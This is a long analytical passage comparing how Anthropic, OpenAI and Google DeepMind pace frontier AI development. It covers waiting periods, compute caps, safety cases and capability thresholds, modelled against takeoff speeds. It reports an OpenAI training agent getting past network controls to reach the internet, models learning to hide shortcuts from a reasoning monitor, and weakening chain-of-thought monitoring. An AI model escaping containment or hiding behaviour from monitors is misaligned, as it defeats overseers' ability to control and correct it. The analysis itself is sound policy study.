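Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It wants time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on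 the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. If the transferred staff stay there, their move could slow capability research for longer than the delayed training run does.

### Why a wait buys so little time

During a waiting period, researchers carry on with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. They lose the difference between the two models for the length of the wait. The next model arrives a little late because a weaker model helped to build it. This delay builds up over several generations and can exceed the wait itself.

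*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates the total delay to superintelligence with the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. Lifland used the project's model for two earlier milestones, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which marks the start of takeoff, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). For comparison, the table includes the compute cap proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

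| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
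| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. His estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only "significantly" better models would delay progress less. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout takeoff, which Anthropic has not promised. Since the figures for waits all come from one group's modelling, their agreement is weak evidence that the modelling is right.

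About half of the delay from a waiting period comes before takeoff starts. That half gives governments and companies more time to prepare, but it does not lengthen takeoff.

The six-week training delay achieves so little because Anthropic keeps researching better algorithms. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have found since November. Lifland calls this unused progress a "software overhang". It can cause a sudden jump once training resumes, and another country could steal it in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The delay may still be worthwhile for better security, which was Anthropic's stated reason for it.

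### Why a cap acts at once

A compute cap removes chips from capability research as soon as it takes effect, so researchers can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of the AI models that help them. A waiting period has no effect until a company finishes a new model, and little effect until AI does a large part of the research.

Larsen and Dean illustrate their plan with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, most of the freed chips would go to serving customers and some to safety work. The company's capability research would slow, but it could earn more from its existing models.

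Cutting the research share of compute from 64% to 15% would slow research to about 48% of its previous pace, if the pace varies with the square root of research compute. Gan (2026) makes that assumption in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a company should divide its chips. The pace falls proportionally less than the compute because researchers drop their least useful experiments first.

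Because a cap limits a share, not an amount, its effect shrinks as the company buys chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a company under a 15% cap would have as much research compute after about thirteen months as it had before the cap. It would still be slower than without the cap, but no slower than in 2026. A government that wanted to hold the pace down would have to keep lowering the percentage.

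A waiting period does the opposite, slowing research more as AI takes over more of the work. It also keeps the newest models away from the research that shapes their successors. Lifland and colleagues value this because it postpones the point at which AI could sabotage that research or train the next model to share its own goals. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap if they have to choose, but would combine the two to get a slowdown that is both immediate and lasting.

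### How the delays change with takeoff speed

The published estimates come from models in which takeoff lasts roughly a year or two. A simple equation shows how a wait would work at other speeds. Let x(t) be the research output the newest model could supply at time t, and suppose that AI does all the research. Without a wait, x grows at rate k·x(t). With a wait of L days, only the model from L days ago is available, so x grows at rate k·x(t − L). Growth then settles at an exponential rate g that satisfies g = k·e^(−gL), which is lower than k.

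If output would double every 30 days without a wait, a 60-day wait stretches the doubling time to 60 days. If output would double every two years, the same wait adds just 40 days to each doubling.

The next table applies the equation to the three reference cases, treating takeoff as five doublings of research output. It models the cap using Gan's square-root rule and a cut from 64% to 15%. The ranges depend on whether the company's stock of chips stays fixed or doubles every six months.

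| Takeoff with no limits | Extra time from a 14-day wait | Extra time from a 60-day wait | Extra time from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks (fast case) | 5 weeks | 16 weeks | 5 weeks |
| One year (middle case) | 7 weeks | 6 months | 7 to 13 months |
| Ten years (slow case) | 7 weeks | 7 months | 1 to 11 years |

These figures are rough, but the 14-day and 60-day results for the middle case are close to those of Gould and Bostock. A waiting period adds weeks or months at any takeoff speed, which would matter a lot in a five-week takeoff but little in a ten-year one. A compute cap slows takeoff by the same proportion at any speed, so it adds the most time when takeoff is slow. If research pace fell in proportion to compute rather than to its square root, the cap would also add about 16 weeks in the fast case.

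Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The comparison is apt in one respect, because under a 60-day wait a new model cannot help to build the next one until 60 days after it is finished, so the loop cannot run through several generations in a month. METR's twelve-week study of Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one.

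However, the calculation treats progress as a series of finished models. In a fast takeoff, most of the gain might come within a single training run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives one of the more detailed designs for a wait, which lets developers continue training a model while they test an earlier version of it. She has good reasons for this. If the wait blocked training too, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and unused ideas would pile up. But the company might already have a superintelligent model by the time the testers finished with the earlier version. The wait would keep the company from using that model, as long as the company could keep it under control.

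### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei's case for pacing depends on what researchers could learn in the extra time. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI from studying them. Today's models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he believes "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

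Amodei's proposed waiting period would not provide that extra year or two, as Gould and Bostock point out, though they take no position on whether it would be enough. Under the equation above, a wait would have to last about five months to add a year to a one-year takeoff, and the nine-month lag that Lifland and colleagues suggest would add about twenty months. Amodei's outline allows an agency to extend the wait this much, but the agency would have to decide early.

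The AI Futures Project thinks that even two years would be too short. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development, and he doubts that companies' plans to have AI accelerate safety research will change this. Larsen and Dean write that the year gained from their own cap is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to prepare something more durable, such as the group's Plan A for an international agreement. Lifland would go further and pause capability research as soon as possible while the US negotiates with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that good management and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence very small.

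Neither side can show how long alignment will take, because nobody has aligned a superintelligent model. But delay does not automatically reduce risk. Gan distinguishes between the risk from each month of running a dangerous model and the risk from each step to a more capable one. Slower research adds months without changing the steps, so it reduces total risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough in that time to outweigh the longer exposure.

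In Gan's main scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Moving some compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers this to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. Allowing cuts in capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point. These figures are not forecasts, since they depend on assumed risks and on how much service customers have to give up. Gan finds more reason to cut capability research when customers give up more. But the results suggest that a slowdown could reduce risk less than hoped if companies did not greatly expand their safety research at the same time.

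The choice between a modest slowdown and a long one matters most if takeoff lasts about a year. In the fast case, an extra year would be ten times the length of the whole takeoff, and any of the proposed measures would add far less than that. In the slow case, the world gets both Amodei's two years and Lifland's "many years" without any law.

### Whether a rival would catch up

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already argued in August that mandatory testing would create long queues of models awaiting approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", as Fortune (2026) reports. A fixed waiting period avoids the queues but still handicaps US companies. Amodei himself thinks US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh. A cap that delays them by a year could erase that lead.

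In Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main US advantage over China is in chips, rather than its lead in models. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. It could give up part of this speed and still keep pace with the Chinese company. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces.

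Parrack adds that a short lead is worth little while China can steal model weights or copy algorithms, and that a slowdown would give companies time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues also point out that if US companies have weaker models and algorithms, Chinese companies have less to steal and learn less from training on American models' answers.

Parrack's figures suggest that if a Chinese company also spent 64% of its compute on capability research, a US company with 3.5 times as many chips could cut its share to about 18% and still match the Chinese company's research compute. The proposed 15% cap is slightly lower, and by the square-root rule it would make the US company about 10% slower than the Chinese one. So the US could keep a cap of about this size for a while without falling far behind, provided that each company competes with one Chinese company of similar rank.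 Parrack concedes that the comparison changes if China pools its chips in one project and the US cannot.

This argument assumes that the advantage in chips lasts. In the fast case it does, because nobody can build a chip factory in five weeks. But China's takeoff could begin while US companies are still holding back, and governments would have only weeks to notice and lift the limits. The argument is strongest in the middle case, because China could hardly close a ninefold gap in a year and the US would have some time to react.

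A slow takeoff weakens the argument considerably. China would match the US in compute after ten years if its stock grew about 25% a year faster. For a single Chinese company to match its US counterpart in that time, 13% a year would be enough. Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines are meant to prevent this, and Mowshowitz lists three bills on the subject that Amodei supports. But the controls would have to survive several changes of government, continued smuggling attempts and a decade of Chinese investment in domestic chipmaking. Parrack treats their failure as one of the main ways the argument could break down. The US could therefore rely on its lead in chips to start pacing, but not to continue through a whole slow takeoff without an agreement with China.

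### Checking that companies comply

Any limit on research, whether a compute cap or a waiting period, gives companies a reason to hide some of it. They could run it on chips that nobody monitors, label capability research as something else, or have it done outside the company. Under a waiting period, an inspector has to confirm that no internal project uses the restricted model and that the company's researchers are not using it, or a competitor's model, through a public product.

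The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to begin by disclosing how they allocate their compute, with outside verification. A company would log every job on its chips, recording how long it ran and who started it. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety work and capability research. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Any work that also makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if its main purpose was safety, because companies could otherwise relabel much of their research as safety work.

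Dean and Larsen concede in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that the basic procedure would not withstand the pressure to cheat in a real slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could secretly spend 21% on capability research. Its research would run about 18% faster than the rules intended, so the cap would keep most of its effect. The 6% figure is the designers' own estimate for a system that no company has yet built.

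A waiting period also needs a definition of a new model, or a company could improve its model in many small steps and never trigger the wait. In annawang's design, the wait applies as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. It starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The wait is initially 10 days and could rise to 90, and an auditor can release a model early in an emergency. Deciding whether a model is substantially more capable still requires measuring its capabilities, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows how uncertain such measurements are. Inspectors would therefore find it easier to enforce a wait that covered every new version than one limited to large improvements.

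In a fast takeoff, waiting periods and compute caps work only if they are in force and inspectors can check them before takeoff begins. A 60-day wait could then stretch a five-week takeoff to about five months, long enough for people to examine at least one model properly and decide whether to stop. Anthropic's 14-day wait would stretch it only to about ten weeks, and no other company has to wait. The preferred form of Amodei's fifth principle would fail at this speed unless the law blocked models by default.

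If takeoff is slow, a waiting period does little harm but makes almost no difference. A compute cap could provide years of extra time, but governments would have to tighten it as companies bought more chips, and keep it in place after the US had lost much of its advantage over China. A cap imposed only by the US would probably not last ten years.

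## OpenAI's safety cases, pauses and proposed capability ceiling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, bases limits on what a model can do rather than on the model's age or how many chips the company's researchers use. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

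OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It rates a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which is where takeoff begins. OpenAI would accept as evidence of this either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the fast case, takeoff would end before anyone could observe the sustained speedup, so OpenAI would have to rely on recognising the agent.

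OpenAI makes these decisions internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it.

### What the two pauses measured

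OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and the pauses show how quickly a leading company can respond. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to the July attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company also tightened network access and permissions in its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

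Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra under that rating, but had to strengthen its safeguards first.

On 20 September, soon after the network controls were tightened, an agent in training got past them and gained limited access to the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

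Detection was therefore fast, and about 90% of the response time came after a person knew. OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models and abandoned the model involved.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra | Agent in training reached the internet |
| Time from incident to pause | At least 18 days | Same day |
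| What OpenAI paused | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | All training and testing of its most capable models |
| Length of pause | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Main changes | Tighter network access and permissions | Training without internet access, automatic stops, safety documentation |

The second response was much faster than the first, partly because the September incident was easier to interpret. Both pauses ended within two weeks, although the first set of repairs left a gap that an agent found a month later. Eleven days is probably too short to find out why a model looked for a hole in a network, though it is long enough to close a known one.

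### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

By 10 November, OpenAI had deployed a system meant to prevent another such delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. The system can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it either alerts staff or has the job stopped, depending on how serious the risk is. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not.

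凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the 35 seconds to a cache that briefly stores permissions. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs lose permission by default. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models. OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown procedures.

At 100 times the 2025 pace, two and a half hours would contain ten days of progress, and 35 seconds about an hour. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so if the monitor only alerts staff, the response still depends on how long they take. The system is also useless once a model is running on computers that OpenAI does not control.

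This arrangement depends on the monitor, and OpenAI's main method of monitoring is getting weaker. It relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI avoids training models on how this text looks, so that they have no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI models, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to fix these problems, partly by also reading the model's internal activity, but he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress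 more and more.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI intends to use safety cases to decide when a halted job may restart. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past incidents.

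OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write rigorous ones, but AI models can behave in new ways at each level of capability. An argument that held for the last model may not hold for the next, so reviewers can't simply reuse it to work faster.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the current procedure in three stages. During research, models stay in closed environments without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing whether the barriers hold. If a model does reach the internet, its job should stop automatically. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, and then monitors its behavior during use. Before a public release, the company adds protection against misuse. A model has to pass a review to move from one stage to the next.

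The first stage matters most for takeoff speed, because a company could go through an entire fast takeoff without releasing anything, and a review held only before public release would miss it. OpenAI's rules for training and internal use at least apply before release, but the company has so far published guidelines for the safety arguments and no standard for accepting them.

### A ceiling relative to people

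On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed extending this approach to the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they go beyond each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

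The first principle goes further than most safety policies because it would apply even to a model that shared human values. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reason, which is that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. With a ceiling set below superintelligence, takeoff could not finish until people chose to raise the ceiling, so the length of takeoff would be a political decision.

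OpenAI suggests perplexity as a starting point for measuring capability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the word or part of a word that actually comes next, and perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its own scores.

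A computer can calculate perplexity quickly and without human judgement, so the measurement could keep up with a fast takeoff. It may also suit OpenAI's other proposal, to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki links better text prediction to models being able to do more without written reasoning, and chain-of-thought monitoring misses that ability.

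However, perplexity has two large weaknesses as a basis for a ceiling. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit and still build a more dangerous model. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model's abilities compare with people's. AI models have been better than humans at predicting the next word for years, including models that could do very little else well. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and the comparison with people would have to come mostly from those.

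The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the current proposal. Objecting that the limits can move is less convincing, because any rule that responds to evidence must allow that. The important questions are who can raise the limits and on what evidence.

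### Why capability is a better clock than the calendar

A waiting period fixes the time between checks, but the amount of progress in that time can vary. Under the equation used for waiting periods above, research output would still double about twice during each 60-day wait in the fast case, and grow by less than a tenth of a doubling in the slow case. A capability rule instead limits how much more capable models may become between checks, and the checks take as long as they need.

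The next table again treats takeoff as five doublings of research output, with a threshold at each doubling, and assumes that development stops during each review. The two-week review matches the time OpenAI took to confirm Astra's rating after announcing the first evidence, and the twelve-week review matches the length of METR's study of Anthropic.

| Takeoff with no limits | With five two-week reviews | With five twelve-week reviews |
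|---|---|---|
| Five weeks (fast case) | 15 weeks | 15 months |
| One year (middle case) | 14 months | 26 months |
| Ten years (slow case) | 10 years and 2 months | 11 years and 2 months |

With twelve-week reviews, development would be paused 92% of the time in the fast case and 10% of the time in the slow case. This wouldn't require anyone to predict the speed of takeoff.

But the rule needs developers to detect in time that a model has reached a threshold. If a model passes two thresholds within one training run and the company tests it only at the end, the review due at the first threshold never happens. Developers would have to test during training and stop the run when the model reaches a set score.

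It also needs reviewers who can judge the safety argument and are willing to reject it. The extra time in the table comes entirely from the reviews. If reviewers approved every model in a day, five reviews would add five days.

### The dispute over pacing by safety case

The AI Futures Project thinks this weakness is decisive for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a rule under which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control.

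He first argues that even if a perfect test could identify every dangerous deployment, the rule would make companies stop too late. Spies could steal the algorithms for a dangerous model before the company had deployed it. Other countries would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, and by the time companies stopped, there might be too little time to negotiate. The rule would also give companies a reason to avoid the tests and public releases that reveal what their models can do.

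No such test exists, which is Westover's second objection. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies and governments pressed them to approve models. He expects the auditors to give in, and companies to carry on as before with official approval.

Westover wants limits that need no safety argument. One option is to ban using models less than six months old for AI research. Another is to cap compute for AI research at 10% of the total compute a company had at the end of 2026. That cap would not grow as the company bought more chips.

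The best reply is that if a company must stop development until it has made a convincing safety case, and nobody can make one, development stays stopped, which is stricter than a six-month lag. OpenAI's version also partly answers the complaint that restrictions come too late, because its documentation applies before training continues and its Critical threshold covers development as well as release. elifland and romeo's comparison of caps and lags was a response to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from capability research.

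Pachocki adds that a fixed capability limit would delay new safety methods if the next ones depend on more capable models, as earlier ones did. Training with human feedback helped to create the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. He also thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to counter dangerous AI built by others. But he writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he favours both stronger safety work and a coordinated slowdown.

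The reply about defaults is logically correct, but it assumes that reviewers will resist pressure to approve a weak safety case. OpenAI's record doesn't yet show whether they would. Its two pauses show that it will stop after a serious incident or a worrying test result, at what it calls a real competitive cost. But both began before it published its guidelines for safety cases, so neither shows what it would do if the only problem were an unconvincing argument. Westover therefore has the stronger argument for 2026. A fixed limit could set the maximum pace, and reviewers could then use safety cases to decide whether a company may go even that fast. His objection depends on risk assessment being immature, so it would weaken if researchers developed reliable methods.

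### If takeoff takes weeks or a decade

In the fast case, automatic halts still work as long as the monitor can recognise bad behaviour, but human review becomes the limit. Staff would have to decide within hours whether to restart jobs run by models that were improving every day, and one more 11-day pause would take up almost a third of the takeoff. A competitor that kept going at 100 times the 2025 pace would gain three years' worth of progress in those 11 days, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to restart early unless its competitors had to stop at the same threshold. A shared ceiling could make the plan work even at this speed, but companies would have to agree on the measurements, the reviewers and the default halt before takeoff began.

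In the slow case, reviewers have enough time, and the science that Westover finds missing could mature. The danger is that approval would become routine. A company that started one frontier training run every three months would ask for 40 approvals in ten years, and each run that turned out well would make the next harder to refuse. OpenAI can also rewrite its own framework. The review process would probably survive a slow takeoff, but without outside reviewers who can refuse approval, the ceiling would tend to rise whenever a company was ready to exceed it.

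## Google DeepMind's plan and its assumption of gradual progress

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has written down the assumptions behind its safety plan, whereas readers have to infer what Anthropic and OpenAI assume about speed from their thresholds and deadlines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, both from people who misuse a model and from models that knowingly act against their developer's intent. The paper lists five assumptions and gives the evidence for each.

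The plan covers AI only up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later research. It therefore applies to the start of takeoff but not the end, and someone would have to extend it while takeoff is under way.

### Five assumptions

| Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Current paradigm: developers will keep building frontier AI from learning and search, with more compute, more data and better algorithms | The safeguards fit models built in this way |
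| No human ceiling: AI will not stop improving at the level of the best humans | AI models help people to oversee other models |
| Uncertain timelines: powerful AI may arrive by 2030 or much later | The safeguards must be usable at short notice |
| Possible acceleration: automated research may set off a feedback loop | AI takes on more of the safety work |
| Approximate continuity: capability will not jump if compute and research effort grow steadily | Researchers test the safeguards as models improve, and prepare only for the next few steps |

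Because powerful AI could arrive soon, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, meaning safeguards that a developer could quickly add to the way it already trains and runs models. These include extra training on the kinds of input that make a model misbehave, limits on the tools and files a model can use, and monitoring in which a system that is cheap to run checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The plan leaves out research that could give stronger guarantees but might take many years, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI.

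An anytime safeguard protects well against an early takeoff. It helps less against a fast one, because the developer still needs time to notice that it needs the safeguard and to check that the safeguard works.

The paper cites estimates of r, the return on research effort. The feedback loop can speed up without more chips only if r exceeds 1. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling of software quality would take about 15% longer than the one before. In other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway loop is plausible enough to plan for.

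### Gradual in compute, not in time

Approximate continuity is the assumption that general AI capability rises fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It sets no limit on how much AI can improve in a month. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance that automated research will cause what looks like a large jump in capability when plotted against calendar time. They would still call this progress continuous, because research done by AI systems counts as research effort, which would also have jumped.

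The paper also allows for some surprises, as long as they are rare, affect only narrow skills and do not take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step. It draws on several kinds of evidence that larger surprises are unlikely:

- A search through the history of technology found several advances that equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but they were rare.
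- Researchers could predict scores on broad sets of tasks to within about 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in training compute.
- Scores on single tasks were less predictable, but the paper found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. Its two examples, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately tricky task, each involved roughly ten times more compute or a larger increase.

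This is fairly good evidence about compute, which researchers have varied over many orders of magnitude. It is much weaker evidence about research effort, because nobody has increased that a hundredfold within weeks. Shah and colleagues also concede that a new way of using a finished model can raise its abilities with few extra resources. If outsiders found such a method, users would suddenly have capabilities that no one had tested for safety.

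The plan relies heavily on its assumption of continuous progress, which justifies preparing only for the next few steps. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the assumptions about human ceilings, timelines and acceleration, but calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell".

If progress is gradual, mistakes should show up while models are still weak enough to study. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one such mistake. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shah and colleagues had warned in 2025 that training a model against its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour.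 Google found the problem in a model that people could still examine, and could correct its methods before the next one.

If progress is continuous, there will be intermediate models to learn from in this way, but there may not be time to study them. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would also do much of the safety work, so each step in capability could still get as much preparation as before. That may be true of work that many copies of a model can share, but it isn't true of a human decision, a long training run or rebuilding a data centre's security.

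### How long a sixfold step takes

Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of that version. The tests had to give a warning early enough that no model would reach a dangerous level before the next round. Anthropic has also used a rule of this kind, with tests at every fourfold increase.

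If effective compute grows g-fold in a year, a sixfold step takes ln 6 / ln g years. The table uses tenfold yearly growth as the 2025 pace, so the ten years of progress in a takeoff multiply effective compute by ten billion. The framework doesn't specify how long a test takes, so the four weeks in the last column are an illustration.

| Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with 2025 | Time for a sixfold step | Growth during a four-week test |
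|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | The same (slow case) | About 9 months | 1.2 times |
| 100 times a year | 2 times | Under 5 months | 1.4 times |
| A million times a year | 6 times | About 7 weeks | 2.9 times |
| 10 billion times a year | 10 times (middle case) | 4 weeks | Nearly 6 times |
| 10 billion times in five weeks | 100 times (fast case) | 3 days | Nearly 50 million times |

A takeoff of this size contains about 13 sixfold steps at any speed, so a rule based on compute always requires the same number of tests. A faster takeoff leaves less time for each one. In the middle case, testers would finish a four-week test just as the next one was due. In the fast case, the model they had tested would be almost ten steps out of date by the time they finished the first test.

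Testing more often does not solve this, because the warning also has to come early enough to leave time for the test itself and the work that follows. Suppose a test takes four weeks and the new safeguards take another twelve. During those 16 weeks, effective compute doubles if it is growing tenfold a year, grows about fourfold at a hundredfold a year, and grows 70-fold at a millionfold a year. Effective compute can also grow sixfold between tests, so the warning would have to come at about a twelfth, a twenty-fifth or a 420th of the dangerous level of effective compute.

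A 420-fold margin equals more than two and a half years of progress at the 2025 pace. A company that used it would have to treat many harmless models as nearly dangerous. Shah and colleagues describe the same problem for unpredictable progress, which requires ever wider safety margins until adequate protection becomes impractical. Very fast progress has this effect even if it is perfectly predictable. The alternative to a wide margin is to pause training until the testers and engineers have finished their work.

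### What the framework requires now

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has no fixed testing interval. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. After further rounds of training, it checks whether the model has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for its safety, and if so, it assesses the new version.

The main tool is a set of "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to a critical capability level, at which it could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. An alert threshold, set slightly lower, should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. Google may test more often or move the threshold if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". These are the right two adjustments, but they are at Google's discretion,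 and the framework does not specify what rate of progress would require them.

Two critical levels concern AI research. The recommended security levels come from RAND's five-level scale.

| Critical level | Definition | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | AI development has sped up substantially from historical rates because people used the model for it | Level 3 |
| Automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

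The automation level roughly marks the start of takeoff. The acceleration level should come earlier, but by definition a model reaches it only after progress has sped up, so the alert threshold has to make up for this delay. The framework also doesn't specify how large a speedup counts as "substantially" faster progress, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling.

Once a model reaches either level, Google prepares a safety case. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, which includes automating AI research. This restricts the feedback loop because it applies even to models that never leave the company. But Google does not need this approval for further development, so it could continue training a stronger model while reviewers were still discussing the last one.

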